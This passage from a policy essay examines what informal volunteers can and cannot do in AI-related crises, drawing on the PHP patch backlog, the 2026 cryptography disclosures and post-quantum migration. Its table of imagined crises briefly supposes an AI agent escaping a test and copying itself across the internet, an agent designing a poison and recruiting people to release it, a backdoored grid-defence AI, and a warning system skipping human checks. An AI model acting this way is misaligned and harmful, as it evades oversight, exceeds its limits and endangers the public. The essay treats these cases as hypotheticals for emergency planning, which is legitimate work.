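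The same programmes can also make the maintainers' problem worse. If a coalition finds 1,000 real flaws in a year and the maintainers can repair only 600, the other 400 remain in private files, where they can leak, and anybody with a similar model can find them again. A coalition that supplies only reports adds to this backlog, and even if it also supplies patches, a maintainer still needs to review each one. The PHP team uses AI to validate reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

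The help PHP added in 2026 was therefore mostly people. Dusch became the Foundation's AI security engineer, Daubois joined in July to sort and fix reports, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make PHP harder to attack. When Dusch's colleagues scanned other PHP projects in the spring, they met only one hostile maintainer, so maintainers seem to welcome reports that come with help.

By December 2026, the AI tools and paid staff had together produced the October patches and seven more critical fixes in November. The protection these releases give depends on how many of the 5.1 million addresses now run a repaired version. That number is a better measure of a repair coalition than the number of flaws it has found.

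## What informal volunteers could and could not do in an AI crisis

An AI crisis is an emergency that is caused or sharply worsened by an AI system, its misuse or its failure, and that requires action within days to months. The PHP2Shell emergency qualifies because AI models made an old flaw much easier to exploit. Outside volunteers had plenty to do once the patch was public. They would have much less to do in a crisis inside a company's own model or a military network.

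### Seven imagined crises

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examines whether the American government could bring in enough outside AI experts during an emergency. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, describe seven crises that they consider plausible within two to five years. The last column below is a judgement based on earlier surges.

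| Crisis | What AI experts would do | What volunteers could add |
|---|---|---|
| A public model pieces together secret details of US satellite coverage from unclassified sources | Find out what leaked and whether other models can do the same | Almost nothing, since repeating the question spreads the secret |
| A military warning system raises alerts from unreliable data and skips the required human checks | Find the cause and restore the checks | Nothing |
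| The AI that defends a power grid contains a foreign state's backdoor | Look for the trigger and design a safe override | Help for small utilities with the same product, if they ask |
| A cyber-espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet | Find the copies and cut off their computing | Patches for the machines it could break into |
| Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model with strong biological design skills | Assess the danger and protect other companies' models | Private reports of where copies are on offer |
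| Attackers trick a company's model into helping them make and release a new pathogen | Trace the model's part and close the gap | Case counts, translation and forecasts, as in 2020 |
| A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and looks online for people to put it in a reservoir | Shut down the agent and trace its contacts | Private tips about suspicious posts |

Volunteers have the most to do in the pathogen crisis, and hardly any of that work concerns AI. People need to count cases and explain the epidemic whether or not an AI model helped start it. The experts' work mostly depends on logs, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or legal orders, which only a company or government can supply.

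The list probably understates how useful volunteers would be. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed AI security practitioners, then kept only crises that clearly fell to the federal government or threatened national security, and where government-coordinated experts could help a lot. They expected industry and state governments to handle many smaller emergencies. They also warned that real crises might fall outside their categories, as PHP2Shell did.

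### Job by job

Volunteers suit a job best if it splits into pieces, is cheap to check, uses public inputs, allows mistakes to be undone and needs no licence. Applied to ten jobs that an AI crisis might create, the tests give these results:

| Job | Suitable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a public log of incidents | Yes | Each report is separate, and a second person can open the same source |
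| Checking public claims | Usually | The evidence is often public, but some checks repeat the harm |
| Testing openly available models | Yes, with private reporting of dangerous results | Anyone can download the model and rerun the test |
| Patching and updating open-source software | Yes, up to the maintainers' capacity | The code is public, but somebody has to review each change |
| Translating guidance | Yes | A second speaker can check a page in minutes |
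| Helping small organisations | Yes, if the owner agrees | The work is simple but goes one organisation at a time |
| Examining a lab's internal model | No | The company controls access |
| Containing stolen model weights | No | Nobody can recall a copied file |
| Shutting down computing | No | It takes the owner's consent or a court order, and can cut off hospitals |
| Work with classified data or legal authority | No | Volunteers lack the clearance or the power |

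An incident log would resemble the COVID Tracking Project's spreadsheet and would need equally careful definitions. If five people report one outage, a careless log would count five incidents. A rise in the count after a television report may only mean that more people have learned where to send reports. The log would also miss a lot. In the escaped-agent crisis, cloud companies give the warning after noticing odd activity in their own records, and volunteers would know only what those companies chose to publish.

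Claim-checking backfires in the satellite crisis, where a user finds that the model reveals secret gaps in coverage and posts about it. A volunteer would normally try to reproduce the result, but each successful attempt produces another copy of the secret. The same applies to a claim that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen. Volunteers can pass such a claim to the developer or a government body and log that they did so, leaving the details out of the log.

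A model that anyone can download is much easier to test than one that runs only on a company's servers. Two volunteers with the same file, settings and question can compare results directly. A company can change the model on its servers between two volunteers' tests, so if the second volunteer gets a harmless answer, the first volunteer's report of a harmful one may still be correct.

Volunteers, however skilled, would struggle to remove stolen weights from circulation. If they persuade websites to delete 190 of 200 copies, anyone with one of the remaining ten can share it again. Volunteers who download the file to study it also create more copies. Even the experts in this scenario spend their time assessing the danger and protecting other companies, which suggests that O'Brien and colleagues didn't expect them to get the file back.

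In the power-grid crisis, even the operators can't safely switch off the suspect AI, because they use it to help protect the supply. An outsider who attacked the system from a laptop could cause the blackout everyone was trying to avoid.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In an ongoing case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies wrote that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

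When a browser connects to a bank, public-key cryptography gives the two computers a shared secret key for scrambling their traffic and lets the bank prove its identity with a digital certificate. Both functions rely on mathematical problems that are supposedly too hard for an attacker to solve. Most websites use RSA or elliptic curves, two older families of methods. Post-quantum methods rely on different problems, which researchers chose because they should resist future quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, has approved some of these methods, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for proving identity.

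On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Volunteers therefore knew which methods to adopt without knowing what was wrong with the old ones.

Some experts tried to work out the problem from the NSA's wording. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, explained in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the agency had told operators to record where they used certain algorithms. The list included the popular 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. He concluded that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than anyone had thought.

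Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew less confident conclusions from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred a larger curve and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. This is a strong objection, because a list that is equally likely with or without a new attack isn't evidence of one. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now accepted a mixture of old and new methods that it had previously opposed. This is good evidence that the agency was in a hurry, but it is little help in identifying which algorithm is weak.

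Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several other hints, which pointed in different directions. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one 256-bit curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume RSA was affected too. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the answer were sworn to secrecy.

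Hurst argued that nobody needed to settle the question before acting, since everyone agreed that systems should end up on the new methods. That is right about the final move, but the answer matters for temporary repairs. Valsorda suggested RSA or the larger curve for systems that can't use the new methods yet. If RSA is also weak, volunteers who spend December moving small websites to it will have wasted much of their effort and will have to move the sites again.

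### When outsiders got the mathematics

Outside cryptographers had checked a different discovery only days earlier. On 16 November Anthropic gave several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) its results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. CIRG had 21 named members, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026).

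CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November. Anthropic had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain lattice problems, but using it against the current standards would take vastly more computation than known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The group therefore advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum methods.

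The check took two weeks, with some help from AI models in refining the attack and estimating its cost. That is quick, but the group consisted of a few specialists who received the results privately, so it is weak evidence of what an open call could do. The check does suggest that secrecy is the main obstacle to a similar check of the December discovery. CIRG also asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, since knowing about failed attacks helps outsiders decide what to trust.

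Anthropic and OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping the methods secret. Unlike PHP's developers, defenders don't need to see the attack, because a programmer can't patch a flaw in mathematics and replacement algorithms already exist. But that argument doesn't justify withholding the names of the affected algorithms, which defenders need to decide what to replace first. Publishing the names would show rival researchers where to look, though Valsorda's guess, if correct, had already done much of that.

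Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, but official control was tightening. He cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the two companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continued. Rules like these could make it much harder to arrange a second review on CIRG's model.

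### What volunteers could replace

The NSA's six steps for moving to post-quantum cryptography start with an inventory of the cryptography in use, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Volunteers can do this step for open-source software without permission, by searching each project's code for old algorithms and listing what they find. They can then propose an update to a library that specialists maintain. They shouldn't write their own replacement, because cryptographic code can pass every ordinary test and still leak the key.

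Public-key cryptography is used to agree on keys and to prove identity. Volunteers can help make key agreement safer one server at a time, because each server that an administrator updates protects its own visitors. Proof of identity is harder, because a system stays open to forgery as long as it accepts any vulnerable authority. If a browser trusts 50 certificate authorities and 49 have changed their methods, an attacker can still forge a certificate from the last one. Browser makers and certificate authorities therefore have to finish that part of the work.

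Updating key agreement is also the more urgent job, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a practical attack exists. A later update can't protect messages that have already been recorded.

The Fediverse community, which runs a network of independent and often small social-media servers, started preparing within days. On 5 December, in *Upgrading Fediverse Cryptography*, Prodromou (2026) told developers and administrators that they could immediately update their software libraries to supported versions, renew their certificates, and start accepting a newer format for signed messages, since the older draft format has no room for the new algorithms.

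Prodromou also warned them not to start rejecting old algorithms yet. If each project invented its own fix, servers might no longer be able to exchange messages, and programmers would need more complicated code to reconnect them. Slow servers could be cut off from the rest. Decentralised surges carry this risk because a repair that works on one machine can still break the network.

Some of the work had to wait for institutions. Small websites often get free certificates from the non-profit Let's Encrypt. Its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) gave early February 2027, about nine weeks after the NSA's warning, as the target for making post-quantum certificates generally available. The schedule depended partly on browser makers. Until the new certificates were available, volunteers could prepare a site for one but could not get one from Let's Encrypt.

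Paid preparation contributed a lot to that early date. A month before the warning, Let's Encrypt (2026) had announced a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which also paid for PHP's audit. The contract covers work on these certificates until the end of 2027.

A few staff at the right organisation can reach far more sites than a crowd can. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes preparations to protect nearly 50 million domains through Certbot, a program that obtains and renews certificates. If 1,000 volunteers each updated five websites a day for 60 days, they would reach 300,000 sites, or about 0.6 percent of Certbot's total. Volunteers would be much more useful helping sites that had no automatic updates or whose updates had failed.

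### Days, weeks and months

The shorter a crisis is, the less of this help can arrive in time. If an AI agent started with ten copies and their number doubled twice a day, there would be 40 copies after one day, 160 after two and more than 160,000 after seven. These rates are invented, but they show why a two-day launch, which was fast for Mission 4636 in Haiti, could be too slow in an AI crisis.

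In the first few days, volunteers can realistically do only what existing tools and groups allow. OpenStreetMap's editors in 2010 and VaccinateCA's callers in 2021 started within a day because their tools already existed. The comparable tasks in an AI crisis are keeping a public log, translating official advice and running simple tests on a downloadable model. Volunteers who have to design a new test first will probably finish too late to help in a crisis that lasts a week.

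Given a few weeks, a group can vet people and build trust. Five weeks after it started, the CTI League had about 1,400 members and was already warning hospitals about security flaws. CIRG's review took two weeks. Volunteers also have time to write patches, though the people who review those patches may still have other work.

In a crisis that lasts for months, volunteers have time to improve their methods, but many leave. Only about 11 percent of the #WirVsVirus projects with public code were still updating it after two months. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many small organisations will surely take longer. By then most of the people who offered help in December will have gone back to other things, so this work needs paid staff or dependable regular volunteers.

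Even the US government's faster ways of hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Informal volunteers may therefore make up much of the extra help available in the first weeks of a crisis, whether or not anyone has prepared for them.

### What AI agents change

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One volunteer can now run several at once, each reading code, proposing changes or comparing documents. This makes it far easier to increase the number of submissions than the number of people who can judge them.

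The measurements from 2026 show how much work reviewers faced. OpenSSL's security reports and enquiries rose nearly eightfold, and PHP's security team handled more than six unhelpful reports for each flaw it announced. These figures don't measure how much an agent increases the useful work a volunteer does, which is harder to establish.

If agents help 40 volunteers submit 800 patches a day instead of 80, with the same average quality, maintainers who can review only 60 will accept no more than before. The extra patches help only if a person or an automatic test can quickly pick out the better ones.

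AI can also do some of the reviewing, but it is a poor check when it tends to miss the same mistakes as the code's author. If a model regularly misses a certain mistake when it writes code, ten volunteers who use that model to check the code may all miss it too. A different model, an ordinary test or a person who knows the program is more likely to find it.

A maintainer can often run the same AI agent as the volunteer. In that case, a stranger's patch adds little that the maintainer couldn't have produced, and the stranger may be hostile. Money for computing, or an afternoon of review by a trusted person, may help more than another 50 patches.

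Routine data entry might need hardly any volunteers. The COVID Tracking Project spent roughly 13,000 hours copying figures by hand because scrapers couldn't interpret footnotes. A 2026 agent can read the footnotes, save screenshots and flag anything unusual for a person to check. If people handled only a tenth of the entries, the work would fall to about 1,300 hours. But a group that automates its easiest work also loses a way to train reviewers, since volunteers who copy figures for a month learn which states' numbers to distrust.

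Agents could also make duplicated work much more annoying to people outside the groups. If 50 groups each have an agent call every pharmacy daily, each pharmacist gets 50 calls a day and may stop answering the phone. The remedy is still one shared list, but the groups need it on the first morning.

People are still hard to replace in work that depends on permission, local knowledge or trust. The owner of a small water utility has to agree before anybody can get into the system. A Haitian who grew up nearby knows what the neighbours call a street. Officials will want a person they can hold to account when a warning turns out to be wrong. An AI crisis adds another reason to keep people involved, because volunteers can't safely rely on an AI model to investigate a fault that the model may share.

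### ALERT, Sentinel and a government reserve

Some people have proposed organising helpers before a crisis. After working on COVID-19, two writers in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to do good, proposed an Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT (technicalities and Jan_Kulveit, 2022, *Case for emergency response teams*). It would have had 30 to 50 reservists, each at least 90 percent sure they could switch to emergency work at two days' notice.

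Between crises, ALERT would have been a "dormant" institution with legal papers, money in the bank and managers on call. A secretary would have watched for trouble and kept the list of reservists up to date. The team would have practised together once a year for seven to 14 days. For 50 people, that comes to 350 to 700 working days, roughly the time of one and a half to three full-time employees.

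The plan drew on Epidemic Forecasting, a group its authors had helped run during the pandemic. They often ran short of project managers, particularly ones who also understood research. They thought that the group worked only because its core members already knew one another, and that training together beforehand would have made it far more effective. These are participants' recollections, but they fit what happened in other surges.

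By October 2022, ALERT had reported seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but it never became a working team. A grant from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, did not arrive, and other funders turned down a smaller version costing a few hundred thousand dollars.

The proposal also had a gap on AI. A commenter on the original post asked what an emergency team for AI would look like, and thought that nobody had a good answer. In a pandemic, the obvious tasks were research, modelling and advising officials. In several of the seven AI crises, though, even 50 capable reservists would have had little to analyse without access to the AI model.

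Sentinel, a small group that forecasts global catastrophes, does some of what ALERT intended to do. It looks for early signs of trouble and has a small response team. One supporter of a new ALERT praised the forecasting but expected the response team to do more harm than good. Forecasting and response need different skills, and someone who correctly predicts a crisis may not know how to manage 300 volunteers.

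O'Brien and colleagues recommend a national AI reserve corps for the United States, with members from companies, universities and non-profits. The government would check and clear them in advance, pay them during a crisis and hold regular exercises. Of the proposals here, only this one could give outsiders access to a classified system within days. O'Brien and colleagues think it may be the only one of their six recommendations that could nearly fill the gap alone. They also suggest "zero-hour" contracts, which would keep experts on retainer for an emergency.

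A reserve would still leave out the many AI experts in the United States who can't get the necessary clearance because they aren't citizens. Past drug use can disqualify others. Conflict-of-interest rules are an obstacle for employees of AI companies, who often own shares or options in the firms they might have to investigate. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take more than a year, so the government would have to start clearing people long before it needed them.

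The reserve and an informal surge would mostly do different jobs. Reservists could examine the faulty model while a larger crowd updated public software and answered small organisations' questions. A non-citizen who is barred from examining the model can still be excellent at updating software or answering questions.

### Cheap preparation

Most of the benefit may come from much smaller arrangements than ALERT. Before a crisis, a group can keep a list of contacts, agree on a report format, find someone who will take the results, and practise. Earlier surges lost a lot of time doing these things during the crisis.

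Having a named recipient for the volunteers' work probably matters most. Mission 4636 was close to shutting down before it learned that the US Coast Guard wanted its messages, and VaccinateCA took nearly seven weeks to get its listings onto Google. In an AI crisis, the recipient might be a software maintainer, a company's security team or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small government body that tests AI models. Somebody there has to agree in advance which reports are useful and how many the staff can read in a day.

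A drill can test in an afternoon whether volunteers' reports get a response. The organisers invent an incident, and volunteers log it, check it and send a report, clearly marked as practice, to the real recipient. If nobody replies, the organisers have found the problem before a real crisis.

Suppose five people each spend two days a quarter preparing, or 40 working days a year in total. If their preparation lets 100 volunteers start useful work five days earlier in a crisis, it gains 500 working days. On average, preparing then saves more time than it takes if the chance of such a crisis is above 8 percent a year. This estimate assumes that all 100 volunteers would otherwise have achieved nothing for five days, which favors preparation, but it also leaves out the greater value of help that arrives early.

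#### False alarms

A team that watches for rare events will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a real crisis comes once in ten years, and the team runs a weekly test that catches 90 percent of real crises but has a 2 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The team would raise about one false alarm a year and one true alarm every 11 years, so about 92 percent of its alarms would be false. If each alarm takes 45 reservists away from their jobs for a week, people will soon stop responding.

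ALERT seems inconsistent about when the team should activate. It says the team should activate at a relatively low threshold of risk, but also that the bar for activation should be high. Both make sense if the response comes in stages. A weak signal could bring five people together for a day, and only they could then call in everyone else.

Public alarms are harder to take back. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how CIRG's website went up with a list of eminent cryptographers and a promise to publish a statement, but no statement. People already nervous about rumours took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets that same week.

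Knodel concluded that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But silence can also worsen a panic. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that the lack of detail about the second discovery had left room for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The two findings are consistent if the trouble came from announcing that something had happened without saying what. A group that had issued routine statements for years would also have caused less excitement than one that appeared in the middle of the rumours, which is an argument for setting up such groups early.

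#### Leaks of dangerous information

Volunteers who test models will sometimes find something that helps an attacker. A larger group will find more of these and include more people who might publish them. The safest arrangement is to give dangerous tests only to the few people the organisers have vetted. Everyone else can test for ordinary failures, such as a model that gives wrong evacuation advice.

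Even careful reasoning from public documents can help attackers, and Valsorda's might have. But he wrote for engineers who had to decide that week what to replace, and the NSA had published the list he relied on. If his reading was right, he probably helped many more defenders than attackers, since any attacker able to exploit such mathematics could have read the same advisory. The balance would be different for instructions that an unskilled person could follow.

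#### Amateurs in the way

Officials in a crisis have little time to answer offers of help, and a badly tested repair can cause another emergency. Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. It would be risky, for example, for a volunteer to change a clinic's settings on a Friday evening and then be unreachable.

The risk is smallest when volunteers follow instructions that the maintainers have already tested, keep a copy of the old settings and stay available until the owner confirms that everything works. Officials can help by publishing one address for offers and a short list of jobs they don't want anyone to attempt. This would take a day to write and could be done before the crisis. A volunteer who quickly learns that nobody wants help with the stolen weights can update a library's website instead.
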